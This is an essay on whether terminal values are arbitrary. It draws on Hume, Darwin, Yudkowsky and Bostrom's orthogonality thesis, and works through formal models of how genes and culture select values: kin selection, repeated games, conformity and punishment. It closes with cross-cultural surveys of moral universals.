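# Are Values Arbitrary or Selected? The Origin of Terminal Goals and the Limits of Persuasion

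## The two claims and the meanings of "arbitrary"

A terminal goal, or terminal value, is something that a person, an animal or a machine wants for its own sake. A parent's care for a child is an example. Philosophers, biologists and, more recently, artificial intelligence researchers have asked where such goals come from and whether argument could give them to a mind that lacks them. A common answer is that human terminal goals come from natural selection and the customs people grow up with, and that no argument would bring every possible mind to share them.

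*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes an artificial intelligence whose only fundamental goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. Suppose this machine has no false beliefs about children and follows every step of the reasoning for caring about them, but nothing anyone could tell it would make it care. Is a parent's care for a child then as arbitrary as the machine's goal? That depends on what "arbitrary" means, and people use the word for at least four different complaints.

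### Means and ends

In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his second *Enquiry* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume described a man who exercises to keep his health. The man wants health because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason why he hates pain. Exercise and health are instrumental goals, because he wants them to help him reach another goal, and freedom from pain is a terminal goal. Hume thought every such chain of reasons had to stop somewhere, because it cannot go on forever. He also noticed that chains can branch. The same man may want health so that he can work, and want to work so that he can earn money, which he wants because it buys pleasure.

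Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, restated the distinction in the language of decision theory in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). His example is a man deciding whether to give penicillin to a sister with pneumonia. The man assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how much he wants it: 1 if she lives, 0 if she dies. He also has beliefs about how likely each outcome is after each action. The expected utility of an action is then

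EU(action) = sum over outcomes of U(outcome) × P(outcome | action).

If he thinks she has a 0.9 chance of living with the drug and 0.3 without it, the expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.3, and he gives her the drug. Now let him learn that she has a dangerous allergy and that penicillin would cut her chance to 0.1. He withholds it. His wish to give her penicillin has vanished because his beliefs about probabilities changed, while the utilities, which stand for his terminal values, are exactly what they were. (A terminal value need not override everything else. If saving his sister somehow destroyed the Earth, he might let her die and still have wanted her to live for her own sake.)

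Yudkowsky himself doubted that the human brain clearly distinguishes terminal from instrumental goals, since "we should ban guns" and "we should save lives" feel like the same sort of conviction, though the first is mostly a view about what reduces killing. JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek, in *Terminal Value*, an encyclopedia entry on the AI Alignment Forum, caution that nobody knows how far the concept applies to living things at all. "Terminal goal" is best treated as an idealization when applied to humans. It still describes something real about the parent, who would find it odd to be asked what the child's welfare is for.

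### What reason can do to a desire

Where the chain stops matters because most successful persuasion happens further up. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume describes a man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious. The longing ceases once someone convinces him that he is mistaken. Hume allowed only two ways in which a desire could be unreasonable, both involving a mistaken belief: it may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or it may lead someone to choose means that will not work.

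Hume argues that reason can correct a belief because a belief represents the world and can misrepresent it. A desire does not represent anything, so it cannot be false, and reason has nothing in it to correct. Hume writes that his anger no more refers to some further object than his being thirsty or over five feet tall does. He holds that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions," and that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched need not have made any mistake of reasoning.

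Hume thought that some of our ends come from human nature and are not whims. He listed "kindness to children" among the instincts "originally implanted in our natures", alongside resentment and the love of life, and he held that the structure of human nature makes us "unavoidably" feel disapproval when we meet barbarity or treachery. On his view, argument cannot produce these sentiments from nothing, and we cannot switch them off. Philosophers who follow Immanuel Kant reject Hume's starting point and hold that reason can bind the will by itself.

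### From Hume to the two claims

Hume said little about who or what did the implanting, beyond a reference to the "Supreme Will" that gave each creature its nature. Darwin offered a mechanism in *The Descent of Man* (second edition, 1874). Among animals that benefited from living together, those that enjoyed company most were best at escaping danger, and those that lived alone died in greater numbers. Darwin then argued that any animal with strong social instincts, including affection between parents and offspring, would acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as developed as a human's. Hunger is intense but brief, and hard to recall once satisfied, while the social instincts are always present. An animal that could remember following the brief impulse at the expense of the lasting one would feel something like remorse.

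A social animal with a conscience would not have to feel remorse about the same things as we do. Darwin wrote that if human beings grew up under exactly the conditions of hive bees, unmarried females would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

The Darwin Correspondence Project's *Moral Nature* includes a letter of March 1871 in which the writer and politician John Morley complained that Darwin had applied natural selection to periods that belonged to "Social Selection". Morley meant that a community selects certain ideals of character for admiration through its opinion, laws and traditions. These ideals then pass between generations "in the air" rather than by physical descent from father to son. Together, Darwin's and Morley's points give the first of the two claims, that human values are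 products of genetic and cultural selection.

The other claim is that no argument compels every possible mind, where a possible mind is any physical system that could exist, form beliefs and act on goals. Hume came close to this claim when he argued that an orator, however fully he describes a villain's cruelty and the victims' innocence, cannot show where the crime is to a listener who feels no indignation or compassion. Yudkowsky made the claim general in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), arguing that a mind is a physical system and that for any system that accepts an argument, one could specify another that does not.

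### Why the claims seem to conflict

Yudkowsky presented both claims in another 2008 essay, *Is Morality Given?*, a dialogue between two characters, neither of whom speaks for him. Subhan, who thinks morality is a kind of preference, points out that natural selection plainly shaped parental love and romance. He also imagines Space Cannibals, an alien species descended from carnivores, who keep their oaths scrupulously and kill for fun. No fact or chain of reasoning would lead them to think murder is wrong. Obert, his opponent, concedes much of this but insists that wanting to murder someone does not make it right. If he took a pill that made him prefer murder, he says, his preferences would change but murder would still be wrong.

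The two claims seem to conflict. A history of selection suggests that human values are not whims, because there is a reason why we love our children and do not love gravel. The Space Cannibals seem to cast doubt on this. If there is a reason to care about children, surely one could state it, and a clever enough alien could see its force.

The confusion comes from the word "reason", which means a cause in the claim about selection and a justification in the claim about the aliens. What caused a value, what (if anything) justifies it, and who can be persuaded of it are three separate questions. Selection answers the first, and the unpersuadable alien answers the third. The two answers are compatible and even fit together, since a mind that selection shaped differently, or did not shape at all, may lack whatever makes our arguments persuasive to us.

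A real conflict requires the further premise that a value is justified only if every mind could be argued into it. Yudkowsky rejects this premise. He says people cling to it because they fear that if some mind could never be persuaded that the sky is blue, then "the sky is blue" becomes mere personal opinion. That fear looks misplaced, since building a mind that denies the sky's colour would not change the sky. The comparison is less reassuring about murder, because we can look at the sky and measure its colour, whereas Subhan and Obert disagree about whether there is anything comparable to check for murder. The example therefore shows only that failing to persuade everyone does not *prove* a belief unjustified.

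### Four complaints in one word

Someone who calls a value arbitrary may mean that it has no cause, that it could just as easily have been different, that it has no justification, or that its holder could change it on a whim. Knowing where the value came from helps settle some of these claims much more than others.

If the value has a traceable history, it has a cause, so the complaint that it has none fails, provided the history is true. Darwin admitted that he did not know the steps by which parental affection arose, and he inferred selection largely from its benefit to the animals that had it.

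Whether a value could as easily have been otherwise depends on what one holds fixed. Given a long-lived social animal with helpless young, indifference to offspring was never an equally likely result, and an account of origins can explain why. If the way of life changes, the values change with it, as Darwin's example of the bees was meant to illustrate. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a "superior bee" would look for a milder solution to its population problem. Darwin answered that many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing infant girls, so he saw no ground for expecting mildness. His reply shows that human-level intelligence is compatible with such practices, but not what a much more reflective creature would value. Whether intelligence makes values converge, as the two men debated, is still disputed.

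A history of selection does not by itself show whether a value is justified. It explains why the bee would feel that it ought to kill its brothers. Darwin moved quickly from there to saying that one course would *be* right for the bee and the other wrong, and his critics attacked him for it. The religious writer Frances Power Cobbe predicted that the general acceptance of his theory would sound "the knell of the virtue of mankind". Darwin replied that he hoped few people held their belief in virtue so weakly. That is a fair answer to a worry about how people would behave, but it leaves open whether the bee's killing, or our horror at it, has any justification. An origin in selection might even count against a value's being true, as the philosopher Sharon Street has argued in a dilemma for those who believe in moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes.

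The remaining meaning of "arbitrary" is "changeable at whim." Most parents could not stop caring about their children by deciding to. Darwin's contrast between lasting social instincts and passing appetites gives some reason to expect this, but how firmly people hold a value is an empirical question about their psychology. Bostrom remarks that humans often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those goals are. Such drift differs from change at whim, because a person whose values shift over twenty years has usually not chosen the shift.

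So a parent's care for a child is not a whim in the ordinary sense, and the paperclip machine's indifference does not make it one. But the machine's goal also has a cause, in the work of whoever built it, and the machine may be unable to drop that goal at will. Having a history and being hard to change therefore do not make the parent's value better than the machine's. Anyone who claims that the parent is right and the machine wrong needs a justification other than the history of either.

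### Why designers of artificial minds took this up

For most of its history this was a question for philosophers, who discussed it through hypothetical cases. It became practical when people began to think about building minds. Bostrom contrasts an artificial mind with an alien from another planet. Because the alien evolved, we could guess that it wants food and safety from injury, perhaps wants to protect its offspring, and is loyal to its group if it is social. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build a machine that wants to count grains of sand than one with anything like human values. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. This implies that making the machine more intelligent would not by itself give it human values.

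If some argument for caring about children compelled every mind, designers could rely on a sufficiently intelligent machine to find it. Yudkowsky wrote *No Universally Compelling Arguments* partly to counter this hope. He also criticized a milder version, in which designers leave a machine free of human constraints so that it can arrive at virtue by itself. One reader, a self-described moral realist, replied in the comments that if ethics has objective answers, humans probably grasp them poorly, and that too much constraint might keep a better mind from improving on us. Yudkowsky asked what code would be running while the machine judged which humans were correct, and where that code had come from. The reader answered that a programmer could not be expected to know this in advance about a mind cleverer than his own. That may be true, but it gives the programmer no reason to be confident about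 where the machine's judgments will lead.

Bostrom's position does not depend on whether objective moral facts exist. He allows that they may, and even that anyone who fully grasped them would feel moved to act on them. A machine could still be excellent at prediction and planning without the faculty needed to grasp them, and lacking that faculty would not make it less powerful.

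## Models of how genes and culture select values

Since the 1960s, biologists, economists and anthropologists have used small mathematical models to look for the steps missing from Darwin's account of parental affection and other values. They imagine a population with two or three variants, specify how many offspring or imitators each gains, and work out which one spreads. Such a model can show whether a proposed route to a value would work, and whether the same route could have led to a quite different value, but it cannot establish what happened in human prehistory.

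### Why selection for fitness produces other wants

A variant's fitness is its expected success in leaving copies of itself. Selection for fitness has produced animals that want food, warmth, sex and the company of their young, rather than fitness itself, and hardly any human has ever set out to spread their genes.

In his last paper, published posthumously in *Evolution and Cognition* (1997), the American psychologist Donald Campbell restated a scheme from 1960. It held that an organism's fit to its surroundings improves only where there is a source of variation, a consistent process of selection and a way of preserving the variants that pass. The crudest form of selection is death. Campbell argued that organisms acquire shortcuts that eliminate bad options before those options can kill them, and that these shortcuts are products of earlier selection.

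Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, illustrates the idea with taste. Suppose some animals in a population have a receptor that makes certain plant chemicals taste foul. Plant poisons tend to be bitter (Ferrari, 2025), so these animals swallow less poison than the others and leave more young. After many generations, almost every animal has the receptor. An animal now spits out a bitter berry within a second, whereas previously the only check on eating such berries was that the eaters died. Campbell called such a mechanism a vicarious selector because it stands in for selection by the poison itself. Sweetness similarly guides animals towards good food. According to the anthropology magazine SAPIENS, foragers who could taste sugar could judge a plant's calories before making the effort to gather and prepare it.

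An animal that spits out a bitter berry knows nothing about poison and does so only because it dislikes the taste. Avoiding bitterness is therefore a proxy goal. It evolved because it correlated with fitness, but the animal pursues it for its own sake.

Fitness itself would have been a very poor goal for an animal. An animal that tried to maximize its descendants would have to forecast how each berry would affect its grandchildren, and it would learn whether it was right only long after eating the berry. *Vicarious Selectors* (Heylighen and Joslyn, 1992) attributes the advantage of a proxy for fitness to speed. A selector inside the organism is simpler than the environment it stands for, so it runs faster and can rule out an action before the action does any damage.

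More complex animals have layers of selectors. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, and one with some imagination can foresee the pain and walk around the bush. Heylighen argues that these selectors never combine into a single utility function, since hunger, fear and cold each respond to a different part of the situation. If he is right, the utilities in Yudkowsky's penicillin example are a simplification, and a person has many terminal goals with no fixed way to weigh them against each other.

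In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander writes that selection gave him hunger, and he worked out for himself that he could satisfy it by opening a fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese. Hume's chains of reasons stop where they do because that is roughly where inherited drives take over from reasoning.

### Executing adaptations

Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, a founding text of evolutionary psychology, concluded that organisms execute the adaptations they have inherited rather than maximize their fitness. Their reason, quoted in the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, is that selection cannot tailor an individual's behaviour to a particular situation and only changes which inherited mechanisms are common. The Wiki adds that if taste buds maximized fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins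 would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) separates several things that people confuse when discussing the purpose of a taste for sugar. Its cause is a long line of ancestors who liked sugar, ate fruit and had children. Its physical form is a molecular sensor wired to circuits that make the eater want similar food again. Its consequence today may be obesity and fewer children, the opposite of its effect on those ancestors. Of these three, only the physical form exists inside the person, and it contains no representation of fitness. Yudkowsky treats what eating chocolate means to the eater as a separate question and leaves it to the eater's moral philosophy.

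Contraception separates the proxy from fitness more clearly than sugar does. For an ancestral human, wanting sex and feeling tenderness towards infants were enough to produce children who survived, so also wanting many descendants would have added little. A couple who use contraception satisfy the desire for sex without producing children, the result that explains why they have the desire. They are making no error of reasoning, because they never wanted sex as a means to descendants.

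Natural selection removes organisms whose selectors systematically mislead them, as Heylighen says, but only over a long enough period in a stable enough environment. Cheap sugar and reliable contraception are recent, and billions of people now follow proxies such as sweetness and sex in ways that reduce their fitness. Selection continues, though. Where contraception is common, people who want children for their own sake should leave more descendants than people who merely want sex, and if this difference in desires is partly heritable, the direct desire for children should slowly spread.

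Felis holds in *Evolved Value and the Foundations of Ethical Theory* that benefits to an organism's fitness are in effect what has intrinsic value for it. Even if this is right as ethics, it does not describe what organisms want.

### Relatives

Taste protects only the animal that does the tasting. In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton showed how selection could produce concern for others by counting copies of a gene in relatives as well as in the animal itself. Under Hamilton's rule, a gene that inclines its carrier to help another animal spreads when

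r × B > C.

C is the expected number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and B is the expected number the recipient gains. Relatedness, r, is roughly the chance that the recipient carries the same copy of the gene through common descent, minus the chance for a random member of the population. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

If helping leaves the helper with 1 fewer offspring and the recipient with 3 more, then r × B for a full sibling is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. This exceeds 1, so the gene gains more copies through the sibling than it loses through the helper. For a cousin, r × B is 0.125 × 3 = 0.375, which is less than 1, so the gene becomes rarer. The benefit to a cousin would have to exceed 8 for the gene to spread. For a stranger, r is zero, so no benefit is large enough for the gene to spread.

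Selection of this kind gives even members of one family different values. A mother is equally related to her two children, so selection favours genes that make her want one child to share with the other whenever the recipient gains more than the giver loses. The giver is fully related to itself and only half related to its sibling, so selection favours genes that make it want to share only when the sibling gains more than twice what the giver loses. If the sibling would gain 1.5 times what the giver would lose, the mother will want the child to share and the child will not want to.

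Animals cannot inspect one another's genes to calculate relatedness, so selection works through cues, such as who is in the nest. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has thrown out the warbler's own eggs, because in most nests, feeding whichever chick begs has meant feeding the warbler's own young. Human adoptive parents also love a child to whom they are unrelated, and their concern for the child is as much a terminal goal as any other parent's. It counts as a misfire only if it is judged by how well it spreads the parents' genes, which was never their goal.

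### Strangers who meet again

Some other mechanism has to explain cooperation between unrelated people. The usual model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single game, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, so two players who care only about their own payoffs both defect and get 1 each.

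Repetition changes this. Let w be the chance that the same two players meet for another round, and suppose that one of them follows a rule that never forgives: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for good. A partner who always cooperates can expect

3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w).

A partner who defects at once gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later one, or

5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w/(1 − w).

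Cooperating is at least as good when 3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w). Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so w must be at least one half. At w = 0.8 cooperation is worth 15 and defection 9, while at w = 0.2 cooperation is worth 3.75 and defection 5.25.

Unconditional defection is stable as well. Among players who always defect, a lone unforgiving cooperator loses a point in the first round of every pairing and never recovers it. With w at 0.8, the unforgiving rule does better than constant defection only when more than one in seven players follow it. So even this simple game has two lasting outcomes, and a population's starting point determines which one it reaches.

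A creature can follow the unforgiving rule without estimating w if it likes those who treat it well and holds grudges against those who don't. The repeated game thus suggests how selection could have implanted the resentment that Hume counted among our instincts. In lecture slides, Hilbe (2025) plotted the results of people playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas against computer programs. Some programs followed rules designed to take the larger share of the gains, and others followed rules that left the larger share to the human. The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played against, but less than the generous programs. People refused to cooperate fully with the extortionate programs, even though this reduced their own winnings. Players who cared only about money would have given in, so it looks as if these people also wanted not to be cheated.

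Reciprocity of this kind breaks down in large groups. If a hundred people share a task and each stops cooperating when someone defects, they punish cooperators as well as the defector. Cooperation also becomes fragile because a larger group is more likely to include a defector. If each partner independently cooperates with a probability of 0.9, nine partners all do so about 39 per cent of the time, and ninety-nine partners do so about three times in a hundred thousand. Yet people build irrigation works and fight wars in groups much larger than a hundred.

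### Copying the successful and copying the majority

Many theorists think that culture fills this gap. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, treat culture as a second system of inheritance. Culture shares many properties with genes, because what people learn from others varies and can be passed on over time. Morley wrote to Darwin about a similar idea, social selection.

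If children copied adults at random, each value would on average keep its share of the population. A change in one direction requires some bias in whom they copy, such as a preference for people who seem to be doing well. Learners can't easily tell which of a successful hunter's habits help him catch game, so they do well to copy many of them, and may pick up his contempt for farmers along with his way of making arrows. A value can therefore spread without contributing to success, as long as successful people happen to hold it.

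Another bias is conformity. Suppose that each learner looks at three people chosen at random, and that a share p of the population holds some value. An unbiased learner who sees two holders out of three adopts the value with probability 2/3. A conformist adopts it with a slightly higher probability, 2/3 + D/3, where D measures the strength of the bias, and a conformist who sees only one holder adopts it with probability 1/3 − D/3. Averaging over all possible samples of three gives the share in the next generation of learners:

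p' = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The last factor is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so the majority grows whichever value it holds. When D = 0.3 and 60 per cent of a population hold the value, the change is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.0144, which raises the share to 0.6144. If 40 per cent hold it instead, the change is −0.0144 and the share falls to 0.3856. Repeating the calculation gives the following shares.

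| Generation of learners | Population starting at 60% | Population starting at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.614 | 0.386 |
| 5 | 0.692 | 0.308 |
| 10 | 0.828 | 0.172 |
| 20 | 0.989 | 0.011 |

The two populations started out fairly similar and were almost entirely opposed by generation 20, although the value was equally useful in both and people in both followed the same learning rule. Their opposition therefore does not imply a deep difference between them.

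It is doubtful how far real people learn by copying the majority. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has argued that the laborious method for removing the poison from some varieties of cassava could only have spread through blind, conformist imitation, because nobody could see why it worked. Mercier and Morin suggest a simpler possibility, that the treatment makes cassava taste better. Taste, an old vicarious selector, would then guide the spread of the custom, and people in different places would tend to settle on the same method without copying the majority.

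In *Cultural Selection*, the philosopher Tim Lewens raises a more general difficulty by arguing that culture can become well adapted without anything like natural selection acting on customs. He draws partly on cultural attraction theory, which holds that people reconstruct what they learn more than they copy it, and that their reconstructions are biased in predictable directions. If the bias is strong and the same everywhere, it would make the two populations in the table converge again. Lewens favours hybrid explanations, which seems right for values, since some are probably much easier for people to reconstruct than others.

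### Punishment can stabilize almost anything

Conformity can preserve a custom that is little burden to anybody, but more burdensome customs need further support, which punishment can provide. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, modelled groups in which people can punish a particular offender instead of withdrawing cooperation from everybody. They found that a strategy they called moralistic can be evolutionarily stable, meaning that once it is common, no rare alternative can spread. A moralist obeys the rule and punishes both people who break it and people who fail to punish.

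For example, a hypothetical group of twenty has a rule that everyone must undergo a long fast, which takes 2 points from each person and benefits nobody. Each moralist takes 1 point from any offender and loses 0.2 points in doing so. If all twenty are moralists, someone who skips the fast saves 2 points but loses 19. Someone who fasts but declines to punish an offender saves 0.2 points but loses 18 to the remaining moralists. Either choice leaves the person worse off, so the fast continues as long as the numbers stay the same.

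A single moralist among nineteen people who do not fast loses 2 by fasting and 3.8 by punishing the others. Her punishment takes 1 from each of them, which is less than the 2 they would lose by fasting, so they keep eating. Not fasting is therefore just as stable as fasting was.

This calculation doesn't depend on whether the fast does any good. The same penalties would sustain a duty to share meat or a duty to avenge insults, which is why Boyd and Richerson's title includes the words "or anything else". The result gives no more reason to expect cooperation than to expect harmful or pointless customs, though people often cite it as an explanation of human cooperation.

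The model also assumes that people punish, which may be what most needs explaining. Henrich and Boyd (2001) note that punishing benefits the whole group, so people who cooperate but leave the punishing to others do better than those who punish. If punishers privately gain enough to make up for what they lose by punishing, punishment can begin to spread, but it cannot get beyond a modest frequency. Penalizing people who fail to punish leads to the same problem, because someone must enforce that penalty too, and so on.

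Henrich and Boyd's solution depends on mistakes being rare. Suppose people accidentally break the rule one time in a hundred, and neglect to punish one time in a hundred when they should. Very few non-punishers then need punishing, and fewer still at each further level. At some level, the advantage of shirking is so small that even a weak tendency to copy the majority outweighs it. Punishment at that level is then stable, which makes shirking disadvantageous at the level below, and so on down to the rule itself. A little conformity can therefore sustain a burdensome system of enforcement, provided that the system is already common.

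Punishment is harder to start, because the lone moralist in the example bears the whole burden. *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation*, an article in Scientific American, describes a 2010 model by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which group members punish cheaters together. They first signal that they are willing to punish and act only if enough others signal too, so nobody has to confront the whole group alone.

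### From obeying a rule to valuing it

Models of punishment can explain why a behaviour persists even if nobody values it for its own sake. Someone who fasts only for fear of the neighbours, for example, has an instrumental goal. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism* (2003), the economist Gintis tried to explain how such behaviour could become a terminal goal. He focused on internalized norms, which are rules that people follow because they value the behaviour itself. A person who has internalized honesty may tell the truth even when lying would benefit them and nobody could find out.

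Gintis built on a proposal by Herbert Simon. Most of the norms that elders teach are useful to the person who learns them, so a general capacity to internalize norms can raise fitness on average. People with this capacity can also internalize norms that reduce their own fitness. Children can't reliably filter these out, and a child who accepted nothing without proof would miss the useful norms too. Gintis notes that internalized norms can persist even when they reduce the fitness of both the person and the group.

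Acquiring goals from one's culture is comparable to having a taste for sugar. In each case, selection favours a general mechanism because it improves fitness on average, and the mechanism then produces particular wants that may have nothing to do with fitness. This may also be why the terminal goals people acquire from their culture can feel as basic as hunger.

### The dispute over competition between groups

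If punishment can stabilize any behavior, competition between groups may explain why so many enforced rules seem to help the groups that have them. A society that punishes cowardice and theft may conquer or outgrow one that enforces useless rules, or attract its members. The first society's rules then spread even if each individual gives something up by obeying them. This can happen without the losers dying, since they may join the winners or imitate them.

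The process depends on differences between groups. For example, one group of 100 people might have 80 sharers and another group of 100 might have 20. Sharing puts individuals at a disadvantage within their group, so the proportion of sharers falls in both, from 80 to 75 per cent and from 20 to 15. But the first group prospers and grows to 160, while the second stays at 100. There are now 120 + 15 = 135 sharers out of 260 people, so the overall proportion has risen from 50 to 52 per cent even though it fell within each group.

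If people move freely between groups, the groups become alike and only the losses within each group remain. Most biologists think that selection among human groups has had little effect on genes, because even modest migration wipes out genetic differences between groups. Richerson and colleagues argue that cultural differences can survive migration, because a newcomer who faces conformity and punishment takes up the local rules. Two neighbouring groups can therefore exchange members for centuries and keep distinct customs. Richerson and colleagues adopt the geneticist George Price's broad definition of group selection, which includes selection among any units above the individual.

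Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, used a model to explain why people punish even strangers they will never meet again. The disadvantage of helping others is the same whether defectors are common or rare, but the disadvantage of punishing almost vanishes when there are few defectors left to punish. Weak competition between groups can then make up for the slight disadvantage that punishers still have relative to people who cooperate but don't punish. In the model, altruistic punishment could therefore evolve in much larger groups than altruistic cooperation could without punishment.

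Others think that group competition is unnecessary. In *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, Bowles and Gintis let punishers expel shirkers from the group and found that punishment could spread without any group dying out. In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) ran simulations designed to be closer to ancestral life. Earlier modellers had usually made punishers respond to every offence and had treated a penalty purely as a loss to the offender. Krasnow and colleagues let punishers act only some of the time and let offenders become more cooperative after being punished. Punishers then regained part of what they lost by punishing, because they benefited from the extra cooperation, and selection on individuals was enough for punishment to evolve.

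Part of this disagreement is about description, since one can often describe the same process as selection among groups or as selection among individuals who live in groups. The rest affects how we explain the origin of values. If Krasnow and colleagues are right, anger at free riders helped the angry person's own descendants and would have evolved without competition between societies. If Richerson and colleagues are right, selection has favoured values that strengthen a group against its rivals, including loyalty and probably some hostility to outsiders. The simulations cannot settle the question, because each side's results depend on assumptions about ancestral groups that are hard to check.

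Both camps also tend to assume that punishers have equal power. In many societies a few people have had most of the power to punish, so one would expect the rules to suit them. A norm of obedience to landlords might be stable because landlords have the power to enforce it, whether or not it helps the group.

### How much is left to history

The models bear on the claim that a value is arbitrary because it could just as easily have been different. Some values, such as indifference to helpless offspring, do poorly from any starting point. So does a willingness to make great sacrifices for anyone, regardless of kinship or past conduct, unless others enforce it. Concern for close relatives and resentment of cheats do well under a wide range of assumptions. Many other values last if they are common and vanish if they are rare.

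A small change to the conformist equation shows how history and advantage trade off within this class. Add a term s for the advantage that people who hold the value enjoy when others choose whom to copy:

p' = p + p(1 − p)[D(2p − 1) + s].

If the strength of conformity, D, is 0.3 and the value's advantage, s, is 0.03, a value that 40 per cent of the population holds at the start still dies out, although its holders do better, because at that level the pull of the majority is twice as strong as the advantage. The value spreads only if it starts above 45 per cent. With the same D, a value whose s exceeds 0.3 spreads from any starting point. A population will therefore reliably adopt values with large advantages, but it may indefinitely keep a value that is slightly worse than an alternative.

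Campbell used Portuguese as an example of a difference that history alone explains. Variation and selection shaped the language at every step of its long descent, but he thought it was in no way adapted to Portugal. Romanian would serve just as well there if it borrowed a few words for gathering cork. History alone may also explain some moral differences between societies, while others may reflect real differences in how people have to live. The models alone can't be used to work out the proportions, which depend on quantities such as D and s that must be estimated from actual societies. The models also apply only to creatures that compete and copy one another, so whether they constrain artificial minds is a separate question.

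## What societies, twins and migrants show about where values come from

Researchers can't randomly assign children to societies to see what they come to value, so they have compared societies that developed largely apart, identical twins with less genetically similar fraternal twins, and migrants' children with the neighbours they grew up beside. Each comparison separates some influences on values but not others.

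### What sixty societies praise

If concern for relatives and resentment of cheats do well under most conditions, as the models suggest, people in most societies should approve of them. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested a broader prediction, that people everywhere consider seven kinds of cooperative behaviour morally good: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting what others already possess. They regard morality as a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation, and they took these seven from biology and game theory. Bravery and deference count as cooperative because rivals avoid a damaging fight when they display their strength and the weaker one gives way.

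Their evidence came from the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of anthropologists' descriptions of societies. They gathered 3,460 paragraphs on ethics and norms from a stratified random sample of 60 societies in six regions of the world. Coders judged whether each paragraph showed people treating any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. Of the 962 judgements they recorded, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, among whom stealing openly could earn admiration as a display of dominance, though seven other passages described them as respecting property.

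Coders found evidence for all seven values in few societies. They found approval of fair division in only 15 per cent of societies, partly because they counted only divisions that settled or prevented a dispute, not general praise for sharing. They also found more of the seven values in societies with more paragraphs in the archive (a correlation of 0.43). A missing value therefore often means only that no anthropologist wrote about it.

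*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the survey to 256 societies by using a program to count words associated with each value. The program agreed with the earlier human coders on about 80 per cent of paragraphs, but this figure overstates how well it detects values, because most paragraphs contain nothing relevant. Human coders had found family values in 138 of the 2,436 paragraphs that both methods covered. The program flagged 579, of which 469 were false alarms.

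| Value | 60 societies, human coders | Same 60, program | 196 further societies, program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Group | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Bravery (program also counts generosity) | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Deference | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Fair division | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

Alfano and colleagues infer that the program overcounts by about as much in the new societies as in the old ones, and therefore that the values are about equally common in both. That is plausible, but the larger sample adds less evidence than one would expect from its size.

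They also read some of the passages themselves and found awkward cases. The !Kung San of southern Africa do not value fighting, and their heroes are healers. Pashtun adults encourage children to steal from other houses and see a successful theft as a sign of self-reliance. One anthropologist wrote that the Navajo insist on repaying every debt, while another wrote that they have no idea of a moral obligation to reciprocate. Either the Navajo disagree among themselves or an anthropologist misunderstood them, and counting words with a program cannot show which.

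### Is "cooperation is good" a finding or a definition?

A result of 961 out of 962 raises the suspicion that the method made it almost inevitable, and the coding rules give some grounds for this. Coders could count a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, although the approving word may have been the anthropologist's own. They also counted people as respecting property if they did not steal from their own group, even if they raided other groups' cattle.

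The theory is further protected from counterexamples because Curry and colleagues hold that people will condemn a form of cooperation only when it conflicts with a more important one. They therefore treated the admired theft among the Chuuk as one cooperative value overriding another. In a comment published with the paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom asked what would falsify the theory, and mentioned anarchists who reject deference and utilitarians who give kinship no special weight. Curry and colleagues replied that such people are outliers, and that the survey had looked for whole societies like them and found none.

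The result is still an empirical finding. The coders could have recorded a society that despised helping relatives, but none of their 214 relevant passages described one. John Locke wrote in 1690 that almost every principle of morality was despised by some whole society, and he was probably wrong about these seven behaviours.

But this does not show that morality consists of cooperation. As Bloom pointed out, one would also have to show that people moralize nothing else, and people nearly everywhere have moral views about sex and the treatment of the dead. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* similarly objects that the theory neglects disgust and ideas of purity. Starting from a theory may also narrow what researchers notice. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* describes an attempt to start instead from traditional lists of acts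 that were supposed to bring divine punishment and derive the categories from those.

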